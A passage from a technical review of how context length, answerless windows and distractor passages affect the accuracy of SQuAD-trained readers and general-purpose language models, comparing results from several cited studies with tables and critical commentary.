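| TechQA | 9.2 | 157 | 18 |

The medical, legal and technical datasets have longer contexts than SQuAD, but they also have much longer answers, and the reader model kept returning short ones. If it always marked 29 characters inside a 93-character answer, its F1 would be about 47, close to its actual score on COVID-QA. The same calculation gives 44 for CUAD and 21 for TechQA, which are above its actual scores, so on those two datasets it must often have selected text outside the correct answer too. These estimates are only a guide because they use average lengths, and the lengths vary a lot.

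BiDAF instead gave answers that were too long, averaging 5,261 characters on CUAD, probably because the start and end it predicts can be pages apart in a long contract.

### The same questions with different text

In *MULTIQA*, Talmor and Berant (2019) removed one of these differences by keeping the questions fixed. They paired TriviaQA questions with text from three sources: Google search snippets, Bing search snippets, and Wikipedia pages. They trained a separate BERT reader on 75,000 examples from each source, then another on all three sets together. The table gives exact-match scores.

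| Training text | Google snippets | Bing snippets | Wikipedia pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google snippets | 60.7 | 53.6 | 43.3 |
| Bing snippets | 57.2 | 53.1 | 39.9 |
| Wikipedia pages | 48.4 | 44.6 | 50.1 |
| All three | 67.7 | 54.4 | 54.7 |

On Google snippets, a reader trained on Wikipedia pages scored 12.3 points lower than one trained on Google snippets, although the questions were the same. On Bing snippets, the reader trained on Google snippets did as well as one trained on Bing snippets. The type of text therefore matters even when the style of question doesn't change. But snippets and encyclopedia pages may also differ in how much text they supply and how often it repeats the answer. The reader also had to compare raw scores between separate pieces of longer material, which could have widened the gap.

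Pooling the sources raised exact match on Google snippets to 67.7, but the pooled reader had three times as many training examples. The gain could come from the variety of text or from the extra examples. A reader trained on 225,000 examples from a single source would help separate the two effects.

Across their larger set of datasets, Talmor and Berant found that readers transferred best between datasets with similar questions and sources of text. Readers transfer fairly well between SQuAD and NewsQA despite the different passage lengths, probably because both datasets contain crowdworkers' questions about a single document. The SQuAD reader reached 69% of the specialist's exact-match score on NewsQA, and the NewsQA reader reached 77% of the specialist's score on SQuAD.

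A reader can score very differently on datasets built from similar sources. SearchQA and the Google version of TriviaQA both combine trivia questions with Google snippets, but the SQuAD reader scored 37.8 on TriviaQA and only 8.4 on SearchQA. Readers trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA themselves scored 60.7 and 52.2. *Bend but Don’t Break?* (Pugaliya, Route and colleagues, 2019) notes that SearchQA's questions and snippets have had common words removed, leaving terse text unlike anything in SQuAD. This is one likely reason for the SQuAD reader's low score there.

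### Windows without an answer

Longer contexts also produce more windows that lack the answer. *An Exploration of Data Augmentation and Sampling Techniques for Domain-Agnostic Question Answering* (Longpre, Lu and colleagues, 2019), an entry in the competition that Fisch and colleagues ran, compared readers trained with and without such windows. Cutting the six training datasets into 512-token windows left 47.3% of the windows without an answer. At test time, every reader had to return its most probable span from any window. The table gives exact match averaged over six unfamiliar datasets.

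| Reader | Maximum window, tokens | Trained without answerless windows | Trained with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 200 | 45.8 | 46.2 |
| BERT | 512 | 45.6 | 46.3 |
| XLNet | 200 | 43.8 | 50.0 |
| XLNet | 512 | 49.6 | 50.7 |

Cutting the window limit from 512 tokens to 200 lowered XLNet's score by 5.8 points when it was trained without answerless windows, but by only 0.7 when it was trained with them. The test documents stayed the same length, so shorter windows meant more windows to compare. Longpre and colleagues suspect the cause is the problem shown earlier with paragraph C, whose wrong answer had a high probability only because the paragraph contained no good alternatives. But training with answerless windows improved BERT's score by less than a point at either limit, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

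Among BERT readers each trained on a single dataset, the SQuAD reader had the best average score, while those trained on the long contexts of SearchQA and TriviaQA did poorly on almost every other dataset. This may be partly because answers in those two datasets are labelled by string matching, so some of the labelled spans may be in sentences that don't answer the question.

### A regression on HotpotQA

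Pugaliya and colleagues looked for what makes questions difficult within a single dataset. In their version of HotpotQA, each question comes with ten paragraphs, two needed for the answer and eight that share keywords with the question. They trained four models on it, including BERT and QANet, and used logistic regression to predict which questions each model would answer exactly right. The possible predictors included context length, answer length, the distance between the two supporting facts, and the number of distractor sentences, which share at least as many words with the question as the answer sentence does. They selected predictors in steps, using a measure that penalises unnecessary ones, and applied a stricter significance test to account for the number they had tried.

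Context length had no significant effect for any of the four models, and including it made the regression fit worse. Pugaliya and colleagues concluded that HotpotQA is hard because it contains distractor sentences and, at least in part, because it requires combining facts, not simply because its contexts are long.

The evidence against length as the cause of these failures is stronger than the evidence for distractors. The paper's main table of HotpotQA results doesn't show how large the distractor effect is. In a hand check of 100 completely wrong answers from each model, 12% of QANet's and 18% of BERT's came from an irrelevant sentence that shared words with the question, while 33% and 22% came from choosing the wrong span in the right sentence.

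For three of the models, Pugaliya and colleagues report that an extra 100 tokens between the supporting facts roughly halved the chance of a right answer. Their odds ratio of about 0.992 produces that result if it applies to each token. But they describe the distance as measured in hundreds of tokens, in which case 100 more would lower the odds by less than 1%.

A regression of this kind finds correlations, and a non-significant result doesn't prove that length has no effect. Every HotpotQA question came with ten paragraphs, so context length varied only with the length of those paragraphs. BERT also trained on contexts cut to five paragraphs and processed them through a sliding window. On SearchQA, longer contexts were associated with slightly higher odds of a correct answer, possibly because the extra text was easy to rule out. Since each model was trained and tested on the same dataset,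 the regression shows what makes HotpotQA hard for a model trained on it, which may differ from what makes a model trained on SQuAD fail there.

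## The same tests on general-purpose language models

General-purpose language models such as GPT-4.1 learn from huge amounts of varied text, not just from short passages that contain an answer. If irrelevant text lowers their accuracy too, SQuAD-style training can't be the cause in their case. The comparison is limited because these models write their answers instead of marking a span in the passage, can sometimes answer from memory, and may have been trained on SQuAD. Even if both kinds of model lose accuracy on the same test, they may do so for different reasons.

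### Unrelated text before the answer

In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth tested GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini on 200 questions each from SQuAD and HotpotQA. For each question, they took a window of up to 256 tokens that contained the answer. They then added unrelated 128-token pieces of other questions' passages in front of it until the context reached the chosen length, leaving out any piece that contained the answer's wording. The table gives exact-match scores.

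| Model and dataset | 256 tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SQuAD | 63.5 | 59.0 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, SQuAD | 54.5 | 54.5 | 55.5 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4.1, HotpotQA | 57.5 | 40.5 | 33.0 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, HotpotQA | 50.5 | 32.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 |

In Dhara and Sheth's results, the loss on HotpotQA is about four times the loss on SQuAD for GPT-4.1 (27.0 points compared with 6.5) and about ten times for GPT-4.1-mini (24.5 compared with 2.5), although they describe it as "nearly twice" as large.

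The SQuAD losses may be noise. They amount to 13 questions for GPT-4.1 and 5 for GPT-4.1-mini, and with 200 questions each score has a 95% margin of error of about ±7 points. Because every length used the same questions, counting the answers that changed in each direction would be a better test. A net loss of 13 would be unlikely to be chance if 13 answers had turned wrong and none had turned right, but it could well be chance if 40 had turned wrong and 27 right.

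To explain the results, Dhara and Sheth assume that the answer window gets attention in proportion to its share of the text. If a question needs *k* pieces of evidence, the window has *s* tokens and the context has *L*, the chance of success is then proportional to

$$\left(\frac{s}{L}\right)^k$$

GPT-4.1 kept 90% of its accuracy on SQuAD's one-step questions and 53% on HotpotQA's two-step questions. With a 256-token window in 2,048 tokens, it should have kept only an eighth and a sixty-fourth. Compounding the 10% loss over two steps doesn't explain the HotpotQA result either, since GPT-4.1 would then have kept 81% of its accuracy and scored about 46% instead of 30.5%.

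The window may explain part of the difference. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one paragraph, and a single window around the answer may leave out some of those facts. The model then has to guess or rely on memory, and irrelevant text may disrupt answers produced this way more easily. The HotpotQA scores therefore don't measure only the effect of added text.

Exact match is also a harsh measure for a model that writes its answers. This may be why GPT-4.1 scored only 63.5% with the short context, well below BERT on ordinary SQuAD. Some of the lost points may come from changes in wording rather than wrong answers. Finally, the answer window always came last, so the test didn't measure the effect of irrelevant text after the answer.

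### Length without rival answers

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to add text that would not distract the models. They split short problems into evidence and a question, and inserted essays or blank spaces between the two. The problems involved adding up three variables from a list of 50, school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval).

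The models also had to recite the evidence, which tested whether they could still find it. With MMLU problems extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited the text exactly in 970 of 1,000 cases, as often as with the short versions, but its accuracy in answering the questions still fell by 24.2%.

Replacing the essays with 30,000 blank spaces usually reduced the losses but didn't eliminate them. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B each still lost at least 7 points on every task, and Llama lost 48 points on the task of adding variables. In a further test, Du and colleagues masked the inserted tokens so that the models could not attend to them.

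| Task | Llama, no gap | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no gap | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Masked tokens receive no attention and cannot supply a competing answer, so the remaining difference is the greater distance between the evidence and the question. Du and colleagues also put the spaces before the evidence, which kept the evidence next to the question. The losses were then up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. Both models encode the relative distance between tokens, and this arrangement does not change the distance between the evidence and the question, so diluted attention is a more likely cause of these losses. The length effect that Du and colleagues describe therefore seems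 to be at least two effects.

A long masked gap may also cause errors because it is unlike ordinary text. On HumanEval, Llama's score fell by 50 points with masked tokens but by only 19.4 with visible spaces.

Larger models lost much less. With 30,000 spaces added, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K and lost 3.9 on MMLU. The results for Claude include two identical rows for different tasks, so at least one row is probably wrong.

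These losses probably have a different cause from most of the failures of SQuAD readers. None of these tasks is span extraction, and the closest to it, reciting the evidence, declined much less than problem-solving did. The gaps are also far longer than the 512 tokens that BERT can process, and BERT readers trained on single sentences handled the unfamiliar positions in whole paragraphs well.

One remedy is to have the model copy out the relevant evidence and then answer from the copy, without the long context. On GSM8K problems with 26,250 tokens of essays added, this raised Mistral's score from 35.5% to 66.7%.

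### Varying length and resemblance separately

Gao and colleagues measured both effects with the same questions. Each context contained one passage that answered a question from Natural Questions, plus repeated neutral filler, "hard" passages on the question's topic, or both. They used a language model to remove any hard passage that contained the answer. The table gives accuracy on 200 questions.

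| Model | 4,000 tokens, none hard | 4,000, all hard | 128,000, none hard | 128,000, a tenth hard | 128,000, all hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 76.0 | 57.5 | 55.5 | 29.0 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.5 | 74.0 | 68.0 | 45.5 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 82.5 | 87.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93.0 | 88.0 | 91.5 | 84.5 | 77.5 |

Making Llama-3.1-8B's context 32 times as long with neutral text lowered its score by 2.0 points. Using hard passages in the short context lowered it by 6.5 points, and doing both lowered it by 27.0. The first two differences are small enough to be partly noise, since another measurement of the short, all-hard condition gave 85.0% instead of 82.5%. Qwen3-Next-80B shows the same pattern with smaller losses. The other two models lost 16.5 and 20.5 points from neutral text alone, so length hurt them substantially even without hard passages.

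Half or more of the total loss came from the first tenth of hard passages, and in Llama-3.1-8B the figure was 58%. But a tenth of 128,000 tokens is about 100 passages, and the number of hard passages may matter more than their share. The next table includes only results in which the hard text totals about 3,200 tokens and the amount of neutral text varies.

| Context length and share of hard text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
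|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens, 80% | 84.0 | 73.0 | 88.0 |
| 8,000 tokens, 40% | 86.5 | 69.0 | 89.5 |
| 16,000 tokens, 20% | 85.0 | 69.5 | 88.5 |
| 32,000 tokens, 10% | 80.0 | 65.5 | 86.5 |
| 64,000 tokens, 5% | 82.5 | 67.5 | 86.0 |

For three of the four models, scores fall by only 1.5 to 5.5 points as neutral text grows from about 800 tokens in the first row to about 61,000 in the last. The score of the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, drops from 60.0% to 36.0% between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens and then changes little. For the other three, the amount of text that resembles an answer matters much more than the total length, as it did for SQuAD readers in the tests with added sentences.

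Random passages reduce accuracy more than repeated filler does. Gao and colleagues started with a context of 131,000 tokens, a fifth of them hard, and removed random Wikipedia passages until 27,000 tokens remained. Accuracy rose even though the amount of hard text stayed at about 26,000 tokens. Until the context was down to about 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose as much as it did when they removed hard passages from a mostly hard context. Below that length, removing hard passages raised accuracy more, because almost none were left in that context.

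The researchers concluded that partial filtering helps mainly by shortening the context. In a second test, they shortened the context while keeping the share of hard text at 20%, 50% or 80%, and accuracy rose by similar amounts in each case. This result is consistent with their conclusion, but the test doesn't isolate length because shortening the context also removed most of the hard text. At 50%, for example, the hard text fell from about 65,000 tokens to 13,000.

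Sharpening attention in the trained model didn't help. Dividing Llama-3.1-8B's attention scores by 0.9 lowered its accuracy at every share of hard passages.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, also changed the surrounding text, hiding facts about invented people either among other people's biographies or among unrelated essays. A version of Qwen2.5-7B built for long contexts did worse when the facts were among biographies, by 7.9% when it had to find one fact and by up to 88.9% on harder tasks that required several. In a separate test at a fixed length, its accuracy fell as the density of distractors rose.

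### One misleading sentence

Resemblance can also mislead a model when the added text is very short. In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) added a single irrelevant sentence to multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The correct answer to one question was "smudge cells", but a sentence about the teardrop-shaped feathers of an aunt's parrot led Llama-3.1-8B to choose "teardrop cells". When the model wrote out its reasoning, it called the parrot a red herring but still used it as a clue.

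Hong and colleagues had one model write several candidate sentences for each wrong option, then kept the one that misled it most. With these sentences added, nine other models, all open-weight and including medical and reasoning models, lost 19 to 32 points. As with AddSent, sentences chosen against one model also misled others.

They then blocked all attention to the added sentence in four of the models. Average accuracy rose from 40.8% to 64.4%, close to the level without the sentence. When the added sentence pointed to the correct option instead, blocking attention to it lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 65.0%, again close to the level without the sentence. The sentence therefore affected the answer through the models' attention to it.

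This is the closest parallel to the failures of SQuAD readers on AddSent, and it shows that a model can be misled by such sentences even if it wasn't trained only on passages that contain the answer. The training passages still mattered for BiDAF, a SQuAD reader, since retraining it with varied misleading sentences removed most of its drop in score. The parallel is incomplete because the medical sentences evoke an answer option, while AddSent's sentences restate the question with a false answer.

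### How random text could change an answer

Added text can also lower accuracy without containing a competing answer, by changing how the model processes the original words. In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) used short prompts that mention, for example, a fishing rod and then a bank. Two separate questions ask whether the bank is a geographical feature and whether it is a financial institution, and the model has to answer both correctly. Adding up to five random Wikipedia sentences sharply lowered the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters.

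They explain this as a problem of timing. A language model updates the vector for each word layer by layer. It has to add information about the fishing rod to the vector for "bank" before it uses that vector to update the vectors for the question. If the random sentences delay the first step, the model updates the question's vectors using a vector for "bank" that doesn't yet distinguish a riverbank from a business. Later layers may correct the vector for "bank", but by then the model no longer uses it to update the question's vectors.

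Several experiments support this explanation. Blocking attention to the random sentences improved accuracy only when applied in the first half of the layers. Copying the vector for "bank" from a later layer into an earlier one produced more correct answers. This worked even when Lepori and colleagues held the copied vector fixed through the layers in between, so extra processing doesn't account for the gain. They counted a success if any combination of layers worked, which gave the method many chances, but adding random noise helped very little even with many attempts.

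In the second sentence of the lighthouse passage, Ada Morrow designed "it". A model has to connect "it" with the lighthouse at Harnwick before it can match Ada Morrow to the question, and extra text might delay that connection. BERT also builds its vectors layer by layer, so a SQuAD reader could fail this way. But the experiments covered only yes-or-no questions and language models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, so they don't show whether SQuAD readers do.

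### Where the answer lies

In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) tested a 1.9-billion-parameter model from nanochat, a family of small language models with public pretraining data. They used questions from SQuAD and Natural Questions whose answers appear in that data. The model received a 200-word passage containing the answer and up to four other passages of the same length. These came from the documents that ranked highest in a word-matching search for the question but lacked the answer. The table gives accuracy on the SQuAD questions, as judged by another language model.

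| Distractor passages | Answer first, farthest from the question | Answer in the middle | Answer last, next to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| 1 | 47.8 | | 50.1 |
| 2 | 43.8 | 42.8 | 48.0 |
| 4 | 36.7 | 36.3 | 45.7 |

Four distractors lowered scores by 18.4 points when the answer came first but by 9.4 when it came last, although the amount of text was the same. On Natural Questions, they lowered accuracy from 49.2% to 37.8% with the answer first. If distractors also hurt GPT-4.1 more when the answer comes first, Dhara and Sheth's design understates its losses, because they always put the answer window last.

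BERT trained on all of SQuAD doesn't show this pattern within a paragraph. The position effect in nanochat therefore looks like a separate weakness, though the passages in this test are also longer than a SQuAD paragraph.

The model got 16.9% of the SQuAD questions right with no passage and 15.4% with only a distractor, so most of its correct answers must have come from the supplied text. But Gu and colleagues didn't include neutral passages, so their results can't separate the effect of adding any text from the effect of adding similar text.

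### SQuAD paragraphs in long contexts

RULER, a benchmark from 2024, tests language models on contexts that can reach 128,000 tokens or more. It includes question-answering tasks that insert distractors into SQuAD and HotpotQA examples (*Predicting Future Utility*, 2026). RULER usually counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer, a more lenient rule than exact match. Du and colleagues ran both tasks on GPT-4o. *Double-P* (2026), which proposes a faster form of attention, gives scores for two unmodified open-weight models. *Merlin* (2026), which tests a tool for removing duplicate text, gives HotpotQA scores for two commercial models.

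| Model | Context, tokens | SQuAD task | HotpotQA task | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4,000 | 90.4 | 71.2 | Du and colleagues, 2025 |
| GPT-4o | 128,000 | 88.2 | 63.2 | Du and colleagues, 2025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16,000 | 82.0 | 64.0 | *Double-P*, February 2026 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16,000 | 59.5 | 50.5 | *Double-P*, February 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8,000 | | 76.0 | *Merlin*, May 2026 |
| Claude | 8,000 | | 76.0 | *Merlin*, May 2026 |
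| Claude | 16,000 | | 74.0 | *Merlin*, May 2026 |

Each *Merlin* score comes from only 50 questions, so the 2-point difference between Claude's scores is one question. All these models are older than the strongest models of late 2026, whose scores may drop less when irrelevant text is added.

At 16,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B scored above 92% on every RULER task that involves finding a planted fact, but much lower on both question-answering tasks. A model's score on finding planted facts is therefore weak evidence of how well it answers SQuAD questions. But the gap isn't all due to added text, because the models would miss some questions even with only the right paragraph.

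A model's average over all of RULER's tasks can't be used in place of its SQuAD score. In *LoongRL* (2025), GPT-4o's average fell from 97.7% at 4,000 tokens to 89.1% at 128,000, a larger drop than on the SQuAD task. Over the same range, DeepSeek-R1's average fell from 98.5% to 85.1%, and o3-mini's fell from 96.6% to 65.4%.

Low scores can also come from the prompt. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that Mellum2 scored close to zero on RULER's question-answering tasks at 128,000 tokens. The model wrote more questions in the same style instead of answering, which the report attributes to the prompt's format.

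At still greater lengths, unfamiliar positions can become the main problem. In *Recursive Sparse Attention*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Qwen3-4B trained on at most 32,000 tokens. At about a million tokens, a version with ordinary attention averaged 1.6% on RULER with one method of extending its range of positions. With another method, which keeps positions within the range used in training, it averaged 40.0%. The distractors were the same, so they can't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues' own method, which also limits positions and attends to only about 1% of the context, scored 60.5%.

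*Weighted State Souping for Efficient Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) uses a newer design called SQuAD-*n*, which mixes the right paragraphs for *n* questions with distractors and requires the model to answer all *n* questions at once. Each right paragraph is then a distractor for the other questions, so a model can't succeed by finding the one paragraph that looks relevant.

On the SQuAD task, GPT-4o lost 2.2 points when its context became 32 times as long. Weaver, the recurrent reader that Raison and colleagues trained on single paragraphs, lost 12.7 points of F1 when given articles about 40 times as long as a paragraph. Part of this difference comes from the distractors, because an article's other paragraphs are on the same subject as the question, while RULER draws its distractors from the whole dataset.

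GPT-4o also processes the whole context in one pass, so it doesn't have to compare scores from separate passes. That comparison caused the losses of Clark and Gardner's paragraph-trained reader, and the language models in these tests have no equivalent problem. However, like the SQuAD readers, they can be misled by text that resembles an answer.
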